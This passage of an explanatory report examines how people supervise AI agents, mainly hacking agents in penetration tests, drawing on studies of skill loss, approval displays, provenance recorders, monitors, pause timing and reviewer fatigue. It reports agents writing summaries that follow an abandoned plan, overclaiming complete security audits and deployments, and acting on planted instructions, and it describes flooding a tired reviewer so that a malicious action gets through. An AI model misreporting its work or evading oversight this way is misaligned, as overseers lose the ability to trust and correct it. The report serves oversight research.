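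The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill, because the margin of error includes a fall to roughly 23%. The AI also hadn't helped the experienced doctors find polyps in more examinations, so they may never have relied on it much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports in its account of the Polish clinics that only one study has found direct evidence of lost skill. The evidence for lasting skill loss among doctors is therefore weak so far.

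### An AI companion for security analysts

The work of a security operations centre is closer to supervising hacking agents. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at a university's centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The team built an AI companion with read-only access to the centre's systems, which investigates a security alert and then drafts a report. For the last four months, they offered it to experienced colleagues and analysed 108 alerts that six analysts had investigated with it.

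The analysts used at least part of the companion's text in 98 of their 108 reports, but they agreed with its verdict in only 72 cases and deleted its recommended action in 34. In 15 cases, the companion gave an uncertain verdict on a type of network tunnel that the analysts judged harmless. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels, information the companion couldn't look up.

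Banstola and colleagues take this as some reassurance that analysts won't trust the AI too much. But the centre's managers had chosen analysts with at least six months' experience because they expected them to be less likely to miss the AI's mistakes, and nobody independently checked whether the analysts' verdicts were right.

The fieldwork can't show whether the companion weakened the analysts' skills, because the researchers measured how much of its work the analysts reused and how long each alert took, but didn't test the analysts without it. Banstola and colleagues also cite a ten-month study of 45 analysts who used language models mainly to interpret data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. That study examined the analysts' queries, which also don't show how well the analysts could work unaided.

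Analysts showed some signs of depending on the companion. In its busiest week, they used it for 65% of the centre's alerts, and one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The same analyst said it took over boring tasks and left more time to investigate in depth, which could improve their skills.

The greater risk may be to the next group of analysts. Most of the centre's staff are students who stay for one or two years. At that rate of turnover, if newcomers got the companion on their first day, then within about two years almost none of the student analysts would probably have learned the job without it. The present analysts learned about the harmless tunnels by working there. Newcomers who accept the companion's verdicts from the start might not learn about them, although they might learn just as well by reading the companion's evidence.

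### Supervisors who never had the skill

Microsoft's "digital escorts", whom ProPublica reported on in 2025, never had the skill to judge the work they supervised. According to The Cipher Brief, they were less technically skilled than the engineers whose changes they entered. Because they entered the changes themselves, they could have stopped a bad one if they had been able to recognise it.

A pilot who has forgotten how to navigate can take a refresher course, but an escort would have to learn the engineer's job. The company would then have little reason to pay an engineer as well. Companies that use agents face the same temptation to hire supervisors who cost less than the experts the agents replaced.

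Working with AI doesn't necessarily teach people the job. The Norwegian study included seven less experienced doctors, who found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using the AI and 39.5% while using it. After they stopped using it, the rate was 36.3%, which was about the same as at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who trained without AI, so it doesn't show that the AI prevented the seven from learning. Some of the seven also did very few examinations in the last phase.

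Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the skills to supervise it. They add that experts rely on AI too much when a task is slightly outside their field, as when a programmer works in an unfamiliar language. They also cite research that describes developers becoming "cognitively distant from the code they must review". A penetration tester who knows office networks well could have similar trouble when an agent moves into a cloud service or a factory control system.

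This loss of skill is harder to avoid with the most capable agents. The models that took over AISI's hardest range built their own tools and did original security research, so even an expert supervisor might see techniques that nobody had practised. But a supervisor doesn't need to be able to find a flaw to know that a machine belongs to a supplier, or that restarting it would stop the client from taking orders. Knowledge of the client's systems and of how an action would affect them probably deserves more training time than advanced intrusion techniques.

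### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, long use of AI agents wears down the critical thinking, vigilance and expertise that supervisors need.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that could make the problem worse, though they don't give an example of it having happened. Developers often train models on people's feedback. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could produce agents that write more confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which supervisors would find even easier to approve without thinking.

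The claim that supervisors lose the skill to judge the work is plausible, but much of the evidence cited for it concerns people who use AI to do their own work. For example, early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model don't show that those people became worse at judging essays. A supervisor who carefully reads 75 requests an hour may see more attack techniques in a week than a tester working by hand sees in a month. Whether supervisors learn from this probably depends on how actively they think about the requests.

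Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Neither point rules out adaptation, but a company would be unwise to count on it when a mistake could take down a client's network.

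### How much practice is enough

The most obvious remedy is for supervisors to keep doing some of the work themselves. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if managers find that idea laughable. Operators may be willing. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

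It is much less clear how often people need to practise. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots trained until proficient and then stopped flying for four months. They could still handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations. US rules similarly let pilots fly alone in good visibility after a gap of almost two years, but allow a gap of at most six months for flying by instruments, which is mentally harder.

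Four months isn't a general limit. Casner and colleagues also cite an anaesthesia study by Boet and colleagues in which, according to its title, complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator. A supervisor who watches agents every day also isn't as out of practice as a pilot who has stopped flying. Monthly practice seems safer than yearly practice for retaining knowledge of how an attack unfolds, but this is only a guess based on other professions.

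The kind of practice matters too. Seven of the 16 airline pilots said their regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the false readings no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies. For supervisors of hacking agents, an exercise with an unfamiliar violation would probably be more useful than another login to the same supplier's machine.

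According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator can teach a system's basic behaviour, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. A penetration tester could therefore practise tracing an attack on a small test network, but a defender who may have to take over within minutes needs to practise on something much closer to the company's real network.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They don't test either remedy, and results from the Polish clinics give some reason to doubt them. Doctors there did 47% of their later examinations without AI, far more manual work than most companies would allow, and still found fewer adenomas. If the AI caused that drop, alternating between assisted and unassisted work didn't prevent it. Rotation may still preserve knowledge, even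 if people make less effort on days without help.

Rotation also costs money. Every hour that the supervisor of the forty agents spends breaking into a machine by hand leaves 75 requests for someone else. The firm would need to hire a second supervisor for that hour or slow the test down. If the supervisor does the manual work on the client's own network, it also helps them keep track of what is there.

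Mitchell and colleagues also propose that supervisors record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. This forces them to think actively and leaves a record that others can check later. The phishing trial in the previous section gives some indirect support. Analysts who never saw the agent's verdicts caught more of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, though they also raised more false alarms.

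Before seeing a hacking agent's proposed command, the supervisor could look at the target and what the agent has found so far, then write down which actions would be acceptable. Deciding first takes extra time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's answer. If deciding first took an extra minute on five requests an hour, it would add five minutes of work an hour. At about 33 seconds per decision, the firm would have to cut nine other requests an hour to make up for it.

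## What the supervisor is shown

Even a supervisor with enough skill and time can judge only what is on the screen, and most approval prompts show only the agent's next command. Suppose one of the forty agents in the penetration test gets into a supplier's machine in the morning, finds a password there and saves it. Nobody notices, because the agents carry out thousands of actions without asking. In the afternoon, the agent asks to log in to the client's customer database. The supervisor approves because the database is in scope, the test allows logins and the account exists. The prompt doesn't show that the agent will log in with a password it was never allowed to take.

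Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the command looks the same wherever the password came from. A filter that checks only the tool and the address would also have allowed the login.

Hossain and colleagues call this kind of failure cumulative, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier events. A reviewer can see a local violation, such as a login to the payroll system, in the request itself. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note with planted instructions leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer cannot tell from the request that the file contains the raw rows the user wanted to withhold.

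### Four displays for the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested what would help by having 80 unpaid volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, each with a different display. The first group saw a prompt with only a short description of the action. The second also saw the exact details, such as which file would go to whom. The third saw all of this plus the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier events in time order. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but with a sentence above the buttons that stated the combined effect of the request and the earlier steps, and linked to the events behind it.

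| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved fewer than half as many harmful requests with the linked display as with the bare prompt, a difference that chance would not easily explain. The effects of the separate steps between those two displays are less certain. After adjustment for the task and other factors, the linked display did 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so linking may have made no difference. By a rough calculation, neither of the two earlier steps would have an effect clearly distinguishable from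 zero.

Part of the improvement came from people refusing more readily. In signal detection terms, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 with the bare prompt to 1.8 with the linked display, while the criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.2. Had people kept the bare prompt's criterion, they would still have approved about 45% of the harmful requests. Refusing readily paid off in an experiment where half the requests were bad. A supervisor who gets 75 requests an hour, nearly all harmless, would wrongly refuse about 11 of them at the linked display's rate, compared with 6 at the bare prompt's. (Those rates rest on only 17 and 10 refusals.)

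Linked prompts also take longer to review. In an hour of nonstop work, one person could review about 221 bare prompts or 108 linked ones. If the same share of each were harmful, the person would stop about a fifth more harmful actions with bare prompts, because they would see about twice as many requests. The linked display is the better choice once something has cut the requests to a number the supervisor can handle.

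The linked display did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, which matters for hacking agents. People approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests with each display. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to convey such a chain, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. Their longest workflows had 12 steps, whereas AISI's range The Last Ones has 32.

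### The recorder behind the display

The linked display follows four design principles. It shows the user's original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. It shows the exact action that will run, and the system checks again if the details change after approval. It gives the combined consequence in one sentence. It links every claim to the events that support it and marks missing evidence as missing.

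For the database login, a display built this way would show the account, the server, and the line of the scope that excludes supplier systems. Its main sentence would be something like "This login uses a password copied from a supplier's machine at 10:14", with a link to the command that copied it. It would leave the reviewer to judge whether the login was a violation, as the display in the experiment did.

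Somebody has to know where the password came from, and the agent's own account isn't a safe source. Hossain and colleagues therefore use a separate recorder, which captures the actions the agent really takes and never reads the agent's description of them. It also tracks ancestry. If the agent writes a new file z after reading files a and b, the new file inherits everything in the histories of both:

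history(z) ⊇ history(a) ∪ history(b)

This is cautious, because the agent may have used only one of the two. The software then compares the history with the user's restrictions and classifies the request as allowed, a violation or unknown.

In a test without people, this software flagged 107 of 120 harmful requests, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless requests. It caught 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. Without the ancestry links, it caught 60% of the cumulative violations, and without any memory of earlier steps it caught 20%.

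Hacking agents would be harder for the recorder to track. An agent can read a password, keep it in its working text and type it an hour later without copying a file. To be safe, the recorder might have to treat everything the agent does after visiting the supplier's machine as drawing on what it saw there, and would then flag nearly all of it. Commands on a client's server can also have effects that a recorder on the testing firm's side never captures. When the researchers withheld part of the recording, detection of cumulative violations fell to 64%. Blocking every "unknown" in that condition let the agent finish only 77% of its legitimate tasks.

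### Showing effects instead of commands

A prompt can show the exact command without showing what it will do, as with the prompt for `python3 setup.py`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives a more dangerous example. An agent asks to run a routine command to build a program, but one of the program's components is malicious. The build reads the user's private login key and changes the command-line settings. More detail about the command would not reveal this, because the same command is harmless when the component is not malicious.

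The paper proposes a file system that holds an agent's changes aside instead of applying them. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it actually changed, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. An agent can't be made to forget a secret it has read, so the system asks for permission before the agent opens files in sensitive places. The agent also sees the effects of each command. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed it in 8. In the other 3, the damage looked like part of the job, so it stayed on hold for the user to judge. The result doesn't show how many users would have rejected it.

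A network defender could review changes to a firewall's configuration in the same way, before they go live. This kind of review is much less useful to a penetration tester, because a login to a client's running server can't be staged first. The supervisor can see only a prediction of its effects beforehand, and someone has to produce it.

### Reading the whole record

Supervisors could instead read everything the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows a trace, which is a running record of its plans, actions and screenshots.

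In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could watch and correct the agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. People found the trace wordy and repetitive. They also found it hard to pick up again after doing something else, which a supervisor of forty agents would have to do all day.

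The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little else. Most steps of a penetration test also look reasonable, including the login with the supplier's password.

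For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant step. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Catching an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace, though this difference could be due to chance. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The detailed results suggest that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came from doubting fewer correct answers.

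When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. The comparison rests on only 11 missed errors per display, and the interval for the difference barely excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raise the possibility that the row of green ticks caused the increase. The ticks came from the agent's trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

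In the experiment with four displays, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the linked display than with the log. The statements in that experiment were all correct, so the result does not establish that the separate recorder was responsible. Nobody has yet tested whether people catch a confident, wrong statement from such a recorder. Hossain and colleagues call this a necessary next study, since a wrong statement could produce the automation bias that the display is meant to reduce.

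### What agents leave out of their summaries

Many supervisors read only the summary that the agent writes when it finishes, not the trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the recorded actions in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions. The average summary referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model given only the summary scored 0.20 at reconstructing the types of action, where 1 is a perfect match.

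The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims. Some omission is reasonable, because a summary that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. One action in eleven would be enough for a supervisor if it were the right one. But summaries weren't noticeably fuller when something had gone wrong, and they left out slightly more than usual in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

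A more troubling result is that the further agents departed from their stated plan, the more their summaries resembled the plan instead of their actions (the correlation was 0.55). When agents followed the plan, their summaries matched what they had done. If an agent abandons a plan that its supervisor approved, its summary may therefore suggest that it kept to the plan. The measure is crude, since it sorts everything into six types of action and most summaries contain only a few claims. It also does not explain why this happens.

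*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims in 435 summaries from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). The paper also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. About 69% of these overstated the success of the work. Users probably notice that kind of error more than others, so its true share may be lower.

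Most of these claims had some basis in fact. In one case, an agent sent off a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but it was for the previous version, and the new one hadn't started yet. A hacking agent could similarly report that it had removed its test accounts from a client's network after the removal command ran without an error on only one of three servers.

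False claims about coverage are particularly dangerous in security work, where a client may rely on an agent's report that it found nothing. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents based on 12 models sets of files to review. One of the five tasks was a security audit of a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, and the agents could say they had read only some of them. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

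Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, so the false claims hid real failures. Detecting these claims required no judgment about the agent's intentions, only a check of whether the record contained each file's text. A testing firm could check a penetration test the same way, by comparing the machines listed in the report with those the agents contacted.

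Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested agents on building and improving other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the record, all claiming that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a supervisor short of time should check claims of success first.

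Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the false claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Asking the same model to find false claims without the detector caught 60%. A summary with the doubtful sentences marked would be more useful to a supervisor than a summary alone, but about one false claim in eight would still be unmarked. The detector also needs a complete record, so, like the recorder, it is limited when an agent acts on machines that nobody is logging.

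### Choices that nobody mentions

A summary can be accurate and still leave out a decision the supervisor would have wanted to make. An agent told to test a client's web shop might find the main server slow and switch to the backup without asking. Its report might accurately describe the weaknesses it found there but never mention the switch.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether AI monitors can find such choices. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did, such as deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. The monitor is given the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that the agent should have asked the user to confirm. Eight models were scored from 0 to 1 on how well their answers matched the reference decision, and their average scores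 ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Every session contained such a decision, and the models had this information, which a monitor in real use wouldn't have.

A separate test added sessions with nothing worth raising. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions that contained an important choice and 88% of those that didn't, so a supervisor would learn almost nothing from its flags. GLM-5.3 flagged 46% and 36%, respectively.

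Monitors did better with organised evidence. Sun and colleagues wrote a program that groups each request with the actions and replies that belong to it, and links related tasks. Using this program, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions it should have flagged and 16% of the others. Seven of the eight models also got better at naming the right decision, though most of the gains were modest. This somewhat supports the linked display, because it suggests that connecting the evidence helps AI reviewers as well as people. But the study didn't measure whether people made better decisions with the monitors' help.

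Monitors that read the raw record did worse on longer sessions. Averaged over three models, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. Sessions in the longest third had a median length of about 86,000 tokens. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range used 73.1 million tokens, and even if only 1% of those were new text, a monitor would have more than eight times as much to read. The benchmark didn't include GPT-6 Astra or its successors, which may cope better.

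### What belongs on the screen

The case for showing the exact action is the simplest, because nobody can approve something sensibly without knowing what it is. Showing the action works best when the screen also shows what it will affect. For a hacking agent, that means the owner and purpose of the target machine as well as its address.

The experiment with four displays added the original limits and the log at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the limits alone help people. The recorder provides better evidence. When Hossain and colleagues stopped it from comparing requests with the user's restrictions, its detection of cumulative violations fell from 86% to 38%, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. Treating sensitive actions as suspicious in general did not make up for the missing comparison with what this user had forbidden. A penetration test's scope may be many pages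 long, so a display would have to pick out the relevant clause, and it could pick the wrong one.

A linked history is probably worth having, even though its advantage over a plain log is uncertain, because it held the same facts and people didn't take longer to read it. The evidence for showing gaps is weaker, since no experiment has compared the same display with and without gaps marked. One of the Microsoft participants liked the checklist because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other displays made the results seem more certain than they were. Half of the people whose agent had guessed the aquarium price never realised that it was a guess, and the display could have labelled it "estimated". A hacking agent's display could similarly mark a password as "source unknown" instead of leaving the space blank.

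No published study has tested any of these displays with security staff supervising hacking agents. Penetration testers might need less help than the volunteers, because they would think to ask where a password came from. But they would face longer chains of steps, far fewer bad requests and a recorder that captures only part of what happens. A display that helped volunteers when half the requests were harmful might do little for a tester who has approved 500 harmless logins that week.

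## When the agent pauses and how often it asks

Even a good display helps only if the supervisor sees it in time to make a decision. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers about the coding agents they use at work. The developers acted before the run, while planning it with the agent, during the run and afterwards.

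### Before, during and after the run

Before handing over a task, some developers spent a long time limiting what the agent could do. One kept a list of things it must never delete. Others kept the default settings. During planning, developers agreed on an approach with the agent and often split the job into small pieces that they could test separately. Several then assumed that the agent followed the plan. This is risky because agents don't always do what they are told; one developer said they sometimes go off on a tangent.

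Once the agent was running, the developers rarely watched it. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer gave the agent new instructions partway through, but they didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The developers did most of their checking afterwards, by reading the code or running tests. Each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts.

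Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The interviews date from mid-2025, so newer agents may be easier to redirect. The developers' habits also suit code, which usually does nothing until someone puts it to use, whereas a hacking agent's commands take effect at once. A supervisor who reviews those commands afterwards may find that the agent logged in to a supplier's machine, but it will be too late to prevent it. A supervisor also can't split an intrusion into small, predictable tasks, because each step depends on the last. Supervisors of hacking agents therefore depend much more on pauses during the run than the developers do.

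### What makes the agent stop

The simplest rule is to pause at every action, but forty agents would then produce 14,400 approval prompts an hour. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that some users switch them off rather than answer hundreds in a session.

Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group of 34 people decided on every action and blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. Another group of 44 decided on only ten actions picked out by a model, including all seven overreaching ones, and blocked 54% of those seven, a difference small enough to be chance. The second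 group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first, but a larger share of its prompts were doubtful cases. Nobody saw more than 18 prompts, which left little time to get tired, so the experiment can't show what fewer prompts would do late in a shift.

A testing firm could instead have its agents stop between stages. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark for hacking agents, divides an attack into reconnaissance, breaking in through a web application, spreading through the internal network and reporting. If an agent went through these stages once, in order, it would pause only three times, causing very little delay. But *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes testers as switching between exploring a network and exploiting what they find, so an agent would cross the same boundary many times. Requests would pile up again if it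 asked for approval at every crossing, but if it asked only at the first, the supervisor would be approving attacks on machines that nobody has found yet.

The stages of a penetration test don't separate safe actions from dangerous ones either. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) warns that large network scans, a common first step, can degrade critical services much as a deliberate attack would. If the agent doesn't ask for approval until it is ready to exploit a vulnerability, its scans may already have taken down a critical service, such as an ordering system.

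Pausing on risk means scoring each action and asking a human only about those above a threshold. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* called this the only approach claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and found no product using it. The automated reviewer that has since become the default in Claude Code does something similar. Risk scoring adds little delay when the scores are accurate, but it misses any action that looks safer than it is. The login with a password taken from a supplier's machine, for example, would probably score low.

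Good scores are also hard to produce. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model score 125 actions of coding agents, many of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Catching every dangerous action required a threshold so low that nearly every harmless one went to a person too. There was also no clear agreement on which actions were risky. When Turan had an AI model label them in the role of three reviewers, the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45.

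Pausing after a fixed number of actions avoids having to judge how risky each one is. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out how to space such pauses. In their model, a person who finds something wrong goes back through the steps since the last pause, corrects the first mistake and waits while the agent redoes the rest. More frequent pauses take more checking time but leave fewer steps to search and redo.

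In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Pausing for checks during a task, rather than checking only at the end, cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229. The pauses saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and almost none when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

A simplified version of this trade-off gives a rule of thumb. Let r be the time a check takes, q the chance that an action goes wrong, and h the cost of each action the agent takes after a mistake. If it pauses every k actions, about k/2 actions follow a mistake before anyone looks. The average cost per action is then

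r / k + q × h × k / 2

which is lowest when

k = √(2r / (q × h))

If a check takes 33 seconds, the agent makes one mistake in every 100 actions, and each action after a mistake takes ten seconds to redo, the agent should pause about every 26 actions. If each of those actions took a hundred times as long to redo, it should pause every two or three.

The rule depends on someone being able to redo the work and on people recognising a mistake when they look for one. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, participants failed to identify the mistake in 5 of 40 trials. Redoing the work also cannot recover a supplier's stolen data. When one action can do most of the damage, the agent has to pause before that action, however few actions it has taken since its last pause. Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring compulsory pauses for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. If forty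 agents shared 75 requests an hour equally, each would pause only once every 192 actions, or 32 minutes.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend review in batches, where the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents the changes together. People can then compare related actions, which could reveal harm that no single step shows. Batch review works well if the changes haven't taken effect yet, as with a set of proposed firewall rules, although none can go live until the supervisor has read them all. If the agent has already made the changes, people can only review them afterwards. They may also approve a bad change in a batch of mostly good ones.

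In a penetration test, it would be sensible for the agent to pause before irreversible actions and before entering a machine whose owner is unclear. A pause after a fixed number of actions is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on an accurate risk score.

### A reviewer who gets tired

Every request uses some of the supervisor's attention, so asking about more actions could make oversight worse. Turan modelled this with a reviewer whose reliability, r, depends on ℓ, the number of requests handled so far:

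r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review and one in five from the 65th onwards.

The simulation uses the same 125 actions, of which 83 are dangerous. Actions that score below the threshold run without review, and the rest go to the reviewer. A dangerous action can get through because its score is too low or because the reviewer is too tired to catch it. A lower threshold reduces the misses caused by low scores but tires the reviewer more.

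| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C at 25, reviewing everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with 35 at the best rate. At the best rate, the reviewer handles 80 requests, and their reliability on each adds up to about 52. This is equivalent to a fresh reviewer handling 52 requests and nobody checking the rest. Reviewing all 125 raises the total only to about 61, because each extra request gets about a fifth of a fresh reviewer's attention. The extra requests also include harmless actions, which push dangerous ones further back in the queue, so the reviewer is more tired when they reach them.

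Turan's result comes from a simulation that assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. The result depends on that curve, because if reliability never fell, reviewing everything would always be safest. Real reviewers don't always fit the curve. The mammogram readers described earlier showed no such decline, and the paid testers who worked with Claude Code approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. In the model, five fresh reviewers with 25 requests each would catch everything, which is far too optimistic.

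The best rate of 64% doesn't apply to hacking agents either, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, and a supervisor of forty agents has time to review only about 0.5% of their actions. But needless requests probably do harm with hacking agents too, if the supervisor's attention fades with use.

An attacker could exploit this. Turan also simulated one malicious action after a stream of harmless ones. When the system referred 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it referred 26%, the reviewer caught the malicious action every time until the stream reached about 100.

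### When nobody answers

The agent needs a rule for what to do when it pauses and the supervisor is busy or away. It can wait for an answer, treat silence as a refusal, or treat silence as consent and proceed.

Waiting is usually safe but slow. It can be dangerous halfway through a change, such as when a defensive agent has removed an old firewall rule and is waiting for permission to add the new one. Refusing lets the agent get on with other work, but the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. A person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue with a different approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected their limit. An automatic refusal should therefore block the target as well as the command. Proceeding puts the supervisor on the loop, and the time limit gives them a chance to object before the agent acts.

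The default may apply to a large share of requests. In the earlier queue model, if expired requests stayed in the queue, a two-minute limit would run out on 39% of requests at 80 requests an hour and on about three-quarters at 100.

The right default depends on whether the action or the delay would do more damage, and on whether anyone could undo it. For example, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* notes that SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a database through a web form, can change or delete data. These defaults would be reasonable for some common actions:

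| Action | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly scanning a few office computers | Proceed | The harm is small and the scan is easy to stop |
| Scanning the servers that take orders | Wait | A scan could overload them |
| Logging in to a machine whose owner is unclear | Refuse | It may belong to a supplier, and the agent has other work |
| Trying SQL injection on a live database | Refuse | The firm can report the suspected weakness without using it |
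| Disconnecting one infected laptop | Proceed | Delay helps the intruder, and someone can reconnect the laptop |
| Wiping a server during an attack | Wait, but disconnect the server | Disconnecting it contains the intruder and is reversible |

If an action goes ahead when the supervisor doesn't respond, an attacker can get it approved by keeping the supervisor busy. An intruder might trick a defensive agent into disconnecting every laptop in the company. Limiting how many actions can go ahead without a response, for example to five laptop disconnections an hour, would contain the damage.

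Software that screens actions also needs a default for uncertain cases. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to classify what each tool can do. If the model fails or reports low confidence, the program asks the user. In a test of a rule banning certain kinds of action, asking in the low-confidence cases cut the share of banned tools that could pass without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of permitted tools that were needlessly interrupted from 4% to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model had misclassified those tools with high confidence.

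### Breaks, rotation and forced delays

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. They also suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break. They don't test any of these measures, and no one else seems to have tested them with people who supervise AI agents.

In one of the studies described earlier, Mackworth found that a half-hour break helped. The evidence against very long shifts is clearer than the evidence for very short ones, because trainee radiologists made more serious errors late in long shifts but baggage screeners gained nothing from stopping after 20 minutes. Short shifts also mean more handovers, and each new supervisor has to learn what the agents are doing. A supervisor on a 20-minute shift might have to hand over just as they came to understand the forty agents'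 work.

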